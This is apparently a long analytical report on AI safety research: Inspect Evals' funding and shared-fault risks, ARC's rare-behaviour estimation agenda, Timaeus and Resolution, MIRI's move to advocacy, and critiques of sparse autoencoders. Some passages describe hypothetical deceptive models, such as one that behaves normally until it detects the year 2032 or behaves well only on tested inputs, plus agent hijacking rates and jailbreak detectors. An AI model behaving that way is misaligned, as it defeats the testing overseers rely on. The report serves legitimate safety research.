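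As more people used the collection and added to it, the maintainers had more code to review and more faults to fix. Arcadia asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. Instead, capacity fell to 1.2, partly because UK AISI's budget was tight and partly because the contract now had to cover value-added tax. The £53,000 Arcadia expected for September to November would pay for about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to meet its own targets, such as responding to most reported bugs within three days. It would leave no time for preventing faults or for urgent requests.

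Arcadia had also been paying some contractors out of its own budget, so the contract had never covered the full cost. It asked donors on Manifund, a website where selected people give away money on behalf of larger donors, for $50,000 to cover the gap until it could find other funders. The grant would bring the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time staff. At that rate, a year of maintenance would cost £360,000, or a little under $500,000.

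Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, gave $10,000. He said the collection was valuable enough for a large funder to give it hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. He said that evaluations weren't his field but that people often neglect open-source tools, and he agreed with Hobbhahn that a larger funder should take over.

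The appeal succeeded, but it depended on a few individuals noticing the gap. Several UK AISI researchers supported it in writing. One called Inspect Evals "core to the work I do", and another said it had transformed his team's research. Their testimony makes it unlikely that UK AISI cut the capacity because nobody there valued the work. A manager with a fixed budget may still put the institute's own tests ahead of upkeep that also benefits METR, RAND and the US government.

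Contributors to Inspect itself have faced similar uncertainty. Anthony Duong, a software engineer who also maintains tools for interpretability research, planned to work on Inspect for two months and stayed for seven. The maintainers accepted 56 of his changes to Inspect and related projects, and Meridian Labs based parts of two packages on his work. Hobbhahn gave him two grants of $10,000 while he looked for longer-term funding. Duong still worked unpaid for five months and then asked for another $10,000. He had estimated his industry pay at about $15,000 a month, so a company would have paid roughly $105,000 for seven months of his work.

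Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains Inspect Evals, according to its November 23 release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Jay Bailey, the project's head of technology, had mentioned a restructuring in an online comment while Arcadia was still running it under contract. The release doesn't name a current funder, so it's unclear whether a large one has stepped in, as Hobbhahn and Nanda wanted.

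The new maintainers also take in less code. Since May 2026, people who write new evaluations have kept the code themselves, and Inspect Evals only lists it in a register. Generality Labs accepts changes to the main collection only from contributors it has already approved and asks everyone else to report faults. These rules save reviewers' time, but they make authors responsible again for maintaining new tests. The collection was created partly because authors often stop maintaining their code after publishing a paper.

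### Errors that reach every user

Even a test that nobody edits needs maintenance, because the software around it changes. The November release of Inspect Evals requires a version of Inspect at least 61 version numbers later than the one from May 20, or about one every three days. In 2025 an update to Hugging Face's software stopped some evaluations from working. Arcadia's users had also seen updates silently change how a test behaved.

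In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 software packages for running evaluations and classified 16,560 problems and requests that users had reported. Most concerned missing features, poor documentation or a failure to check inputs. Only 8.3% involved scoring errors, but that is probably an underestimate, because users report only the faults they notice. A test of ordinary software usually passes or fails, whereas an evaluation typically produces an average score, so a fault may only move it from, say, 62% to 58%, which could easily be mistaken for a real difference between models. Fewer than one in ten packages could alert users when scores fell between runs.

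A fault like this does more damage in a shared tool. CAISI based its version of the Cybench hacking test on the one in Inspect Evals. If a badly configured sandbox had stopped models from finishing the exercises, the British and American governments could both have concluded that a model was worse at hacking than it was, and their agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. Two teams with separate code would probably have made different mistakes, and someone might have noticed the gap between their scores and looked for the cause.

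Sharing also makes faults easier to fix, since one correction reaches everyone who updates. But this works only if maintainers have time to make corrections and users trust the result. In 2025 some of Arcadia's users said they didn't trust the implementations and ran their own checks, repeating work the collection was supposed to save them.

Abbas and colleagues also warn that a central collection could lead everyone to run the same tests and miss important abilities. Their own selection criteria add to this risk. They favored evaluations that other researchers already cited and that had earlier results for comparison. Those preferences are sensible for a small team, but they put tests of new dangers at a disadvantage, because such tests start with neither citations nor earlier results. Once a test is in the collection, it becomes easier to run, so more papers use and cite it.

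Petri's ready-made seeds could have a similar effect. If every developer relies on them, they may all improve their models in the same situations and overlook the same gaps. Researchers can write their own seeds, but the default set is quicker to use and lets them compare their results with other people's. Anthropic says a model's absolute score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behavior being measured, which is largely arbitrary.

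A popular tool can also spread a particular way of counting results. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct past results from 124 units of Inspect Evals and found enough stored evidence for only 14. The other 110 tests weren't necessarily faulty, and many still run, but a new run can't show whether an old result was right. They could reconstruct results from AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers manage to hijack an AI agent. Under the published method, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 about 21% of the time and against GPT-4o-mini about 27%. Under another documented method, which Qin and Tong class as disputed, the same underlying results gave 32% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4o-mini, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 was the safest of the three under both methods, but which of the other two looked safer would depend on the tool's default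 method.

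## How organizations built around one safety agenda work

Some organizations, unlike the developers of Inspect, commit most of their effort to one idea about what will make AI safe. Three nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Timaeus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have each pursued a mathematical agenda and published accounts of how it went. In late 2026 ARC is still pursuing its agenda on its own. Timaeus's leaders have taken theirs into a larger organization, and MIRI has mostly replaced research with public advocacy.

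### ARC and the search for explanations

Developers mostly test an AI model by running it on many inputs and looking at what it does. This can miss behavior that is very rare or appears only in conditions they can't reproduce. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC wants to analyze the calculations inside a model to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic.

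ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a simple case. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure it. If they knew about the three conditions, they could measure each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

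Real networks are far more complicated, so ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. One algorithm would find an explanation and another would use it to make estimates. ARC calls its standard for the second algorithm the matching sampling principle. If testers average a model's output over *N* random inputs, their expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in the same computing time:

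*average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ average variance ÷ N*

The averages cover many randomly chosen questions about the network, because an explanation meant for a single question could just state the answer. The algorithm also isn't allowed to assume that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, a tester would guess that it always does, but ARC's algorithm would barely change its estimate without a structural reason to. This matters because a deceptive model might have learned to behave well on exactly the inputs that testers try.

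Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as executive director in mid-2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, and he gives this less than even odds. A method that explained trained networks using about as much compute as training them would support both bets. If explanations existed but took a thousand times as much compute to find, the first bet would be right but the agenda would have little practical use.

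ARC's successes so far are mostly in the easier cases. Its methods are competitive with sampling on several problems about random mathematical objects, including simple networks with random weights. In 2025 ARC also had a partial solution for a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique from 2026, accepts that some of the mathematics is strong but finds its connection to safety unclear. That seems fair, since a random network has no learned behavior that could be hidden.

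ARC researcher Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to describe the structure that training creates. He says continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't yet explain how that would work. Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly but gives no budget or staff numbers.

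### Timaeus and the geometry of training

Timaeus launched in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. If each setting of the parameters is a point on a landscape, the loss is the height at that point. Timaeus hypothesizes that the shape of the landscape around a trained network reflects the algorithm the network has learned. If so, researchers could study the algorithm by measuring the shape, and influence what the network learns by changing the data during training.

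The learning coefficient, *λ*, is a central quantity in the theory. It measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the required loss gets lower. When *ε* is small, the volume of settings with a loss within *ε* of the minimum is roughly proportional to *ε* raised to the power *λ*. If a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its loss is *a² + b²*, the good settings form a disc. Cutting *ε* to a quarter cuts the disc's area to a quarter, so *λ* is 1. If the loss is just *a²*, *b* makes no difference and the good settings form a strip. Cutting *ε* to a quarter only halves the strip's area, so *λ* is ½. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer parameters have to be exactly right.

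The theory was mathematically sound before Timaeus existed, but it might have been useless for real AI systems. In its first progress update, Timaeus listed two main doubts, which were whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. If the answer to either had clearly been no, most of the agenda would have failed. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that its researchers had validated the theory within deep learning and applied techniques derived from it to models with billions of parameters. These results largely answer the first doubt. They don't show that measuring the landscape makes a model any safer, which is more important and harder to show.

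Timaeus began with four people and $145,000, and for 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million. In June 2026 its leaders joined researchers from UK AISI's alignment team to found Resolution, a nonprofit that will pursue several agendas at once and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The founders say singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behavior to aim for, so it needs other kinds of research.

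A month later the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. The funder's chief executive called this its biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is 64 times Timaeus's funding for 2025. Coefficient Giving made the decision six weeks after the first conversation.

### MIRI's mathematical program

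MIRI's researchers believed that a safe, very capable AI would need a design people could understand from the start. In *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, MIRI favored precisely specified decision algorithms over methods such as genetic algorithms, which produce systems nobody designed in detail. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, the study of what counts as good reasoning for a machine that has limited computing power and is part of the world it reasons about.

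In 2017 MIRI began another program, which became its largest. Its leaders hoped to find new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Finding a practical alternative would have supported the idea, but not finding one was harder to interpret, because at any point MIRI might have been only a few years away. MIRI also kept most of this work private, so outsiders couldn't judge its progress.

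MIRI's public work came mostly from smaller programs. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without first fixing the boundary between the agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider. MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $4.38 million that year.

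### The case for concentration

An organization with one agenda can develop expertise that a general group would struggle to match. Winer writes that ARC still learns important lessons each time it builds an estimator for a new kind of network, and the same few people can use those lessons on the next one. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on singular learning theory at Timaeus, and he might not have done so for an organization that planned to spend a tenth of its time on the theory.

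Concentrating on one agenda can also produce ideas that improving a general tool would not. Better versions of Inspect will measure more accurately how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they won't estimate the chance of behavior that never occurs in a test. Somebody has to work on the theory for years, with few results, to make that estimate possible.

Christiano argues that those years should come now. He puts the chance that existing safety methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. If they do, delaying AI development would probably add months or years, not decades, and people would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, so it would be a bad time to start a difficult theoretical project. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover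 from, say, 20% to 19.6%. These are his guesses about his own organization, but they help explain why he would choose a project that he expects to fail.

A single agenda also lets researchers design a test around one question. ARC used to work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it has but doesn't reveal. For example, a model that predicts security camera footage might have the information that a burglar has tampered with the camera and still predict a normal picture. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says this problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. Under the matching sampling principle, by contrast, researchers can test whether an estimator competes with sampling. ARC has opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. A general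 collection of evaluations probably wouldn't include such a test, because hardly anyone outside ARC needs it.

Resolution's founders accept much of this but think small groups are no longer enough. They write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train the most advanced models. Small groups struggle to pay for the engineers they need to automate research, or for the security that AI companies may require before sharing their best models. Ideas also spread slowly between organizations. If they share ideas every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will do so only a handful of times before then.

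Resolution gives each research director substantial control over direction, culture and hiring within a shared organization. This structure is much like Roivant's group of single-drug subsidiaries. Resolution is too new for anyone to know whether it will keep the advantages of a small team.

### How MIRI stopped

In December 2019 MIRI felt that its 2017 program was making steady progress, but it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that the program had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

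Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The decision was partly about speed, because he thought the field was working to a deadline and an approach moving too slowly should make way for one that might be ready in time. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new approaches.

MIRI did not settle on a new strategy until 2023. Its 2024 account of the change shows that MIRI had changed course several times before.

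| Period | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–12 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent Foundations and the young alignment field |
| 2017–20 | The new research program, with more engineering |
| 2021–22 | Looking for a better plan |
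| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

By 2023, MIRI's leaders had lost more of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. After the release of ChatGPT, they also found the public and policymakers more receptive than they had expected. MIRI now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. By late 2025 it had about seven people working on communications and a second team working on governance, and it did only a small amount of technical alignment research. Its output in autumn 2026 consisted of policy memos, public statements and a news channel called AI StopWatch.

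The new strategy rests partly on a belief that alignment research everywhere has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's own failure is weak evidence for that. If Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI failed because of the problem itself or because of its approach, we can't infer much from its failure about the chances of ARC or Timaeus, whose methods are quite different.

### Do specialists keep a failing agenda alive?

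Guedj and Scharfstein's model predicts that people will continue a project for too long when their skills and jobs depend on it, and that plenty of cash makes this worse. MIRI in 2020 is a counterexample, because the people who had been most excited about the program ended it while spending was at its highest and donors were still giving. They ended it publicly, within about a year of first admitting disappointment. Other researchers have also cut back on their own methods, including a Google DeepMind team whose negative results appear in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

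But Soares and Yudkowsky could stop without losing their jobs. MIRI had reserves, and its donors were supporting a mission that could outlast any one agenda. In 2024 MIRI was unsure whether those donors would pay for policy work, but they eventually did. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled its reserves. A company whose only drug has failed can rarely count on its investors to fund such a different kind of work.

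The specialists had more to lose when an organization changed strategy. MIRI's Agent Foundations program was separate from the one that failed in 2020, but it no longer fitted MIRI's strategy, and the team left at the end of June 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of its researchers, wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and then on grant applications and job hunting. The team planned to continue the same research independently, which is consistent with either attachment to the agenda or a correct judgment of its value.

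Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued in a note to the 2024 strategy that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI would stop supporting research to be done during the pause. Drug companies mostly risk stopping too late, but a safety organization can also stop too early, especially when the work is cheap and few others are doing it.

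ARC's record is harder to interpret. Hilton's team tried to estimate rare outputs from small language models, and methods that looked inside the model did better than plain sampling but worse than sophisticated black-box methods. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. Mathematicians often turn to an easier problem when they are stuck, usually for good reason, but a team that couldn't accept a bad result might do the same, much as drug developers blame the dose for a failed trial. The way to tell the difference is to see whether ARC returns to trained language models and outperforms black-box methods there.

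There are some signs that ARC is willing to face bad news. Its blog promotes a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher, on the obstacles to its agenda. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied to one of them, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC had much clearer answers in 2026 than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting ones. Christiano says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He could also do plenty of other work, including advising governments, so his career doesn't depend on the agenda.

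Neither Christiano nor Winer commits ARC to stopping if it hasn't achieved a particular result by a particular date. A funder could reasonably ask for such a target, for example an estimator that beats sampling on a small trained network with several layers by the end of 2027.

Timaeus's researchers may now find it easier to abandon an idea, since Resolution has other agendas they could work on, but the terms of the grant do less to encourage this. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and the rest is a base commitment. A biotech investor would usually hold back some of the money until a trial gave results. Coefficient Giving may have no comparable result to wait for, but Resolution could receive the full amount by growing quickly, even if its research went badly.

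### How ARC's evaluation team became METR

ARC once did two very different kinds of work. Its theorists looked for explanations of neural networks, and a team called ARC Evals tested what AI models could do. In September 2023 the team announced plans to leave, and in December it became METR, a separate nonprofit. METR describes its time at ARC as an incubation period on its blog.

The two projects had little reason to stay together. METR's measurements of AI agents are useful even if nobody ever finds a good explanation of a neural network, and ARC's theorems don't depend on what today's agents can do. METR needs engineers and access to AI companies' models, while ARC mainly needs mathematicians and time. After the split, a donor who doubted ARC's theory could still fund METR, and ARC's theorists could no longer use the evaluation team's successes to justify their budget. Three years later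 both organizations are still operating, though nobody can know how they would have done together.

The split also left ARC with less to fall back on. Centessa had a better drug to fund when it dropped one, and MIRI turned to policy when its research failed. If its research agenda fails, ARC will no longer have a successful evaluation team to move its staff and money to.

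## Why projects that share a technology can fail together

Projects that depend on the same idea offer much less protection against each other's failure than ARC's theory and evaluations did. A drug platform usually creates this problem because its owner uses one technology in every program. Popular research methods can create the same problem in AI safety.

### How a shared technology limits the odds

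If a company has ten independent drug projects, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

Now suppose all ten use a technology that has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each project has a 20% chance of success. If it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, and the company still expects one success on average. But its chance of at least one success is now

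*0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%*.

Adding projects can't raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 50%, because half the time the shared technology doesn't work for any of them. Spreading the projects over two technologies with the same odds helps more.

| Projects | Independent | All on one technology | Split between two technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 56% |
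| 20 | 88% | 49% | 69% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 75% |

A company with ten projects on one technology gains about five percentage points by starting ten more, but it would gain eleven by instead moving five of the original ten to a different technology.

Whether correlated failure is a problem depends on what a second success is worth. The company with one shared technology is less likely to produce any successful drugs, but when it does, it averages 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the company with independent projects. An investor who can sell every drug may value the two companies equally. Patients waiting for the first treatment for a disease would prefer the independent projects, and so would anyone who mainly needs one reliable way to tell whether an AI model is deceiving its users.

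In the earlier valuation example, a shared technology made the later programs more valuable because the company waited for the first result before starting them. A company that starts ten programs at once takes on the same shared risk without that benefit.

### Why separate companies crowd into one approach

Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, note that a project can fail because its approach is a dead end or because the particular attempt fails even though the approach is sound. In their drug data, the approach is the biological target and the attempt is a drug aimed at it. Of 125 Alzheimer's projects that companies started between 1998 and 2008, 49 relied on the idea that the protein beta-amyloid causes the disease. If that idea is wrong, nearly all of those drugs will fail, however well they were designed.

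Companies can crowd together like this even when each is choosing sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, approach A has a 50% chance of being sound, approach B has a 40% chance, and an attempt at a sound approach works half the time. Suppose success is worth $100 million, and two companies that both succeed share it equally. If one company is already working on A, a rival can expect $18.75 million from also working on A and $17.5 million from trying B, so it chooses A.

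A single company running both projects would gain nothing from succeeding twice, so it would care only about succeeding at least once. The chance of that is 37.5% if both projects use approach A and 40% if one project uses each approach, so the company would try both.

Arora and colleagues tested this idea on 49,866 projects that 3,845 firms started between 1996 and 2023. They grouped the projects by disease area and year, and counted a project as successful if it reached Phase I. They measured the variety of targets with entropy, which is higher when companies spread their projects evenly over many targets.

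Targets were more varied where firms ran more projects each, but the paper gives several different sizes for the effect. The increase from one extra project per firm is more than three standard deviations in the abstract, 3.4 in the introduction and 1.65 in the results section. Dividing the published regression coefficient (0.651) by the standard deviation (0.857) gives only 0.76. One extra project per firm is also a very large change, since the average was 1.2. A more typical difference in projects per firm between areas is associated with an increase in variety of about 0.28 standard deviations.

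More variety went with a better chance that at least one drug reached Phase I. The regressions imply an increase of about 20 percentage points for each standard deviation of variety, or 28 after allowing for the numbers of firms, targets and projects. The figure is 25.9 in the abstract and 20.3 in the introduction. Individual projects did slightly worse where firms ran more of them, as the model predicts, though this pattern disappeared in a smaller sample that allowed for newly discovered targets. Arora and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but they point out that an area with unusually good science should have more success per project as well as variety.

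Firms with a single project in an area were more likely to try something new. Of their projects, 54.9% used a target that nobody had yet tried in that area, compared with 45.9% for firms with several projects there. So a mixture of the two kinds of firm may work best.

These results don't show that platforms spread risk. Arora and colleagues count targets, so a company that uses one technology against eight targets looks diversified even though all eight drugs could fail if the technology does. The single-project firms weren't necessarily small, either. Public companies ran just one project in an area 63.3% of the time, and private companies 61.5%.

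AI safety researchers who each choose the agenda they think most promising may crowd into the same one, especially if each wants the credit for solving the problem. A funder making several grants is in the same position as the model's company with two projects, so it may have a reason to support a somewhat less promising approach because fewer people are trying it.

### Sarepta's virus shell and the cuts to mRNA vaccines

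Two platforms ran into trouble in 2025 for very different reasons. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. It was also developing treatments for the limb-girdle muscular dystrophies, a related group of diseases. Elevidys and several of these experimental treatments used the same virus shell, AAVrh74, to carry different genes into muscle.

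Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. A 51-year-old man then died of liver failure in a trial of one of the limb-girdle treatments. That treatment carried a different gene, so the third death made it harder to attribute the problem to Elevidys alone. In July the FDA halted the limb-girdle trials, revoked the platform designation and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then paused shipments. It had already announced that it would cut about 500 jobs, more than a third of its staff, and pause most of its limb-girdle programs.

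Sarepta's technology failed only in part, whereas the arithmetic above assumes complete failure. Shipments soon resumed for boys who could still walk, and in November the FDA restricted Elevidys to those patients and added its strongest type of warning. Sarepta's older Duchenne drugs, which don't use a virus, stayed on sale. Sarepta also had RNA interference programs licensed from another company. The older drugs and these programs gave it some protection that more gene therapies in the same viral shell would not have provided.

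The mRNA projects lost their support without a new scientific failure. On August 5, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended some contracts and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It had already canceled funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in May. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Many vaccine scientists disagreed, because the COVID vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness. A year later the FDA, which is part of the same department, approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine.

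The projects belonged to different organizations and aimed at different viruses, but they lost funding together because one funder judged them by their technology. The department did not cut its other mRNA work, although a cancer treatment may use much of the same chemistry. So projects can also fail together because they share a funder, even if they have little else in common.

### Sparse autoencoders and the tools around them

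Interpretability researchers built several tools around one technique, the sparse autoencoder. They turned to it because neurons, the individual units in a neural network, were hard to interpret. When a model processes a word, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study because many responded to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Models would have been fairly easy to read if each neuron had stood for one concept, as researchers had hoped.

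The leading explanation was superposition. On this view, a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the model's activations as a mixture of a few entries:

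*x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ*

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a dictionary entry, and each *z* is the strength of that entry. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and keeps nearly all the *z* values at zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with roughly 80 to 320 entries active at a time. If the entries match concepts the model uses, a researcher might find an entry for deception and check when it becomes active.

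Training many large dictionaries is expensive, so researchers shared them. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Researchers could load a Gemma Scope dictionary in SAELens, free software for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders. They could then infer what an entry might mean by looking up the texts that activate it on Neuronpedia, a public website. The three tools saved researchers a lot of work, but much of their value depended on sparse autoencoders being a good way to understand a model.

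### What happened when researchers tested the dictionaries

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical test. They trained detectors to recognize harmful requests to a model, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. They then tested the detectors on jailbreaks that weren't used in training.

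The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples which combination of activations indicates harmful intent. The team expected the dictionaries to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples, and one using about 20 entries fit them but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

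Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in four difficult conditions: few examples, very uneven categories, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods didn't consistently improve results. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cite other teams' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior.

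DeepMind's team responded by giving less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It also suggested that the field had invested too much in them, which is what Arora and colleagues' model would predict if many groups had chosen the same promising approach. Nanda (2025) described a broader change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chose safety-related problems that it could test on current models, instead of aiming for a nearly complete understanding of a model. It gave exploratory work about two weeks before looking for an objective task that could confirm its value. Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to reconstruct activations more accurately, and much more after it began asking what sparse autoencoders could do.

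In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported a test of whether those scores show that a dictionary has found real concepts. They used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a fairly good score.

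They then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. The best of these almost matched normally trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training, on how well a short description predicted when an entry was active, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on editing the model's answers.

The best version wasn't wholly random, however, because each dictionary entry could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which left it considerable room to learn. Versions with completely fixed entries were clearly worse at reconstructing activations and editing answers. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the usual scores, but it doesn't show that training accomplishes nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call it a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against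 SAEs as a paradigm."

The technique's defenders can also point to uses that these tests mostly don't cover. To use a linear probe, someone must first decide what to look for and collect examples. Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, and that they lost to simpler methods mainly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Researchers at DeepMind had used them to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also detect faults in a dataset, so it's unclear how large this advantage is.

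Another defense is that better autoencoders may fix the problem. Smith and colleagues caution that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and in 2025 they found a new type, Matryoshka, encouraging. A year later, Matryoshka was one of the three types that recovered 7–9% of the features. TopK, which recovered 43%, is a better argument for continuing. The choice of design makes a large difference, at least on artificial data. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none.

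### The return to neurons

In late 2026 researchers began to question the original reason for building dictionaries. Nick Cammarata argued that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped discover one of the standard examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he reexamined the neuron for cats and cars and found that it responded to a V shape common to both.

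Cammarata also audited a language model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He estimates that roughly 90% of the halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on his cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what he counts as one function.

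*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements from another model. For each piece of text, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of the neurons. A judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easy, but it would still be hard to score that well with meaningless descriptions.

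Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They describe a neuron that responds to questions about both a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its effect on the output is consistent even though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

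This work also has critics. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. These objections are partly about different things. A researcher could know what most of a model's parts do and still not understand how they work together to produce a plan or a lie.

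inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found another problem. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but the number still rises. Keeping the increase in error to the same 2.9% took about 14,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 286,000 in the largest. This doesn't show that any particular neuron is hard to read, but it means somebody would have to read a great many of them.

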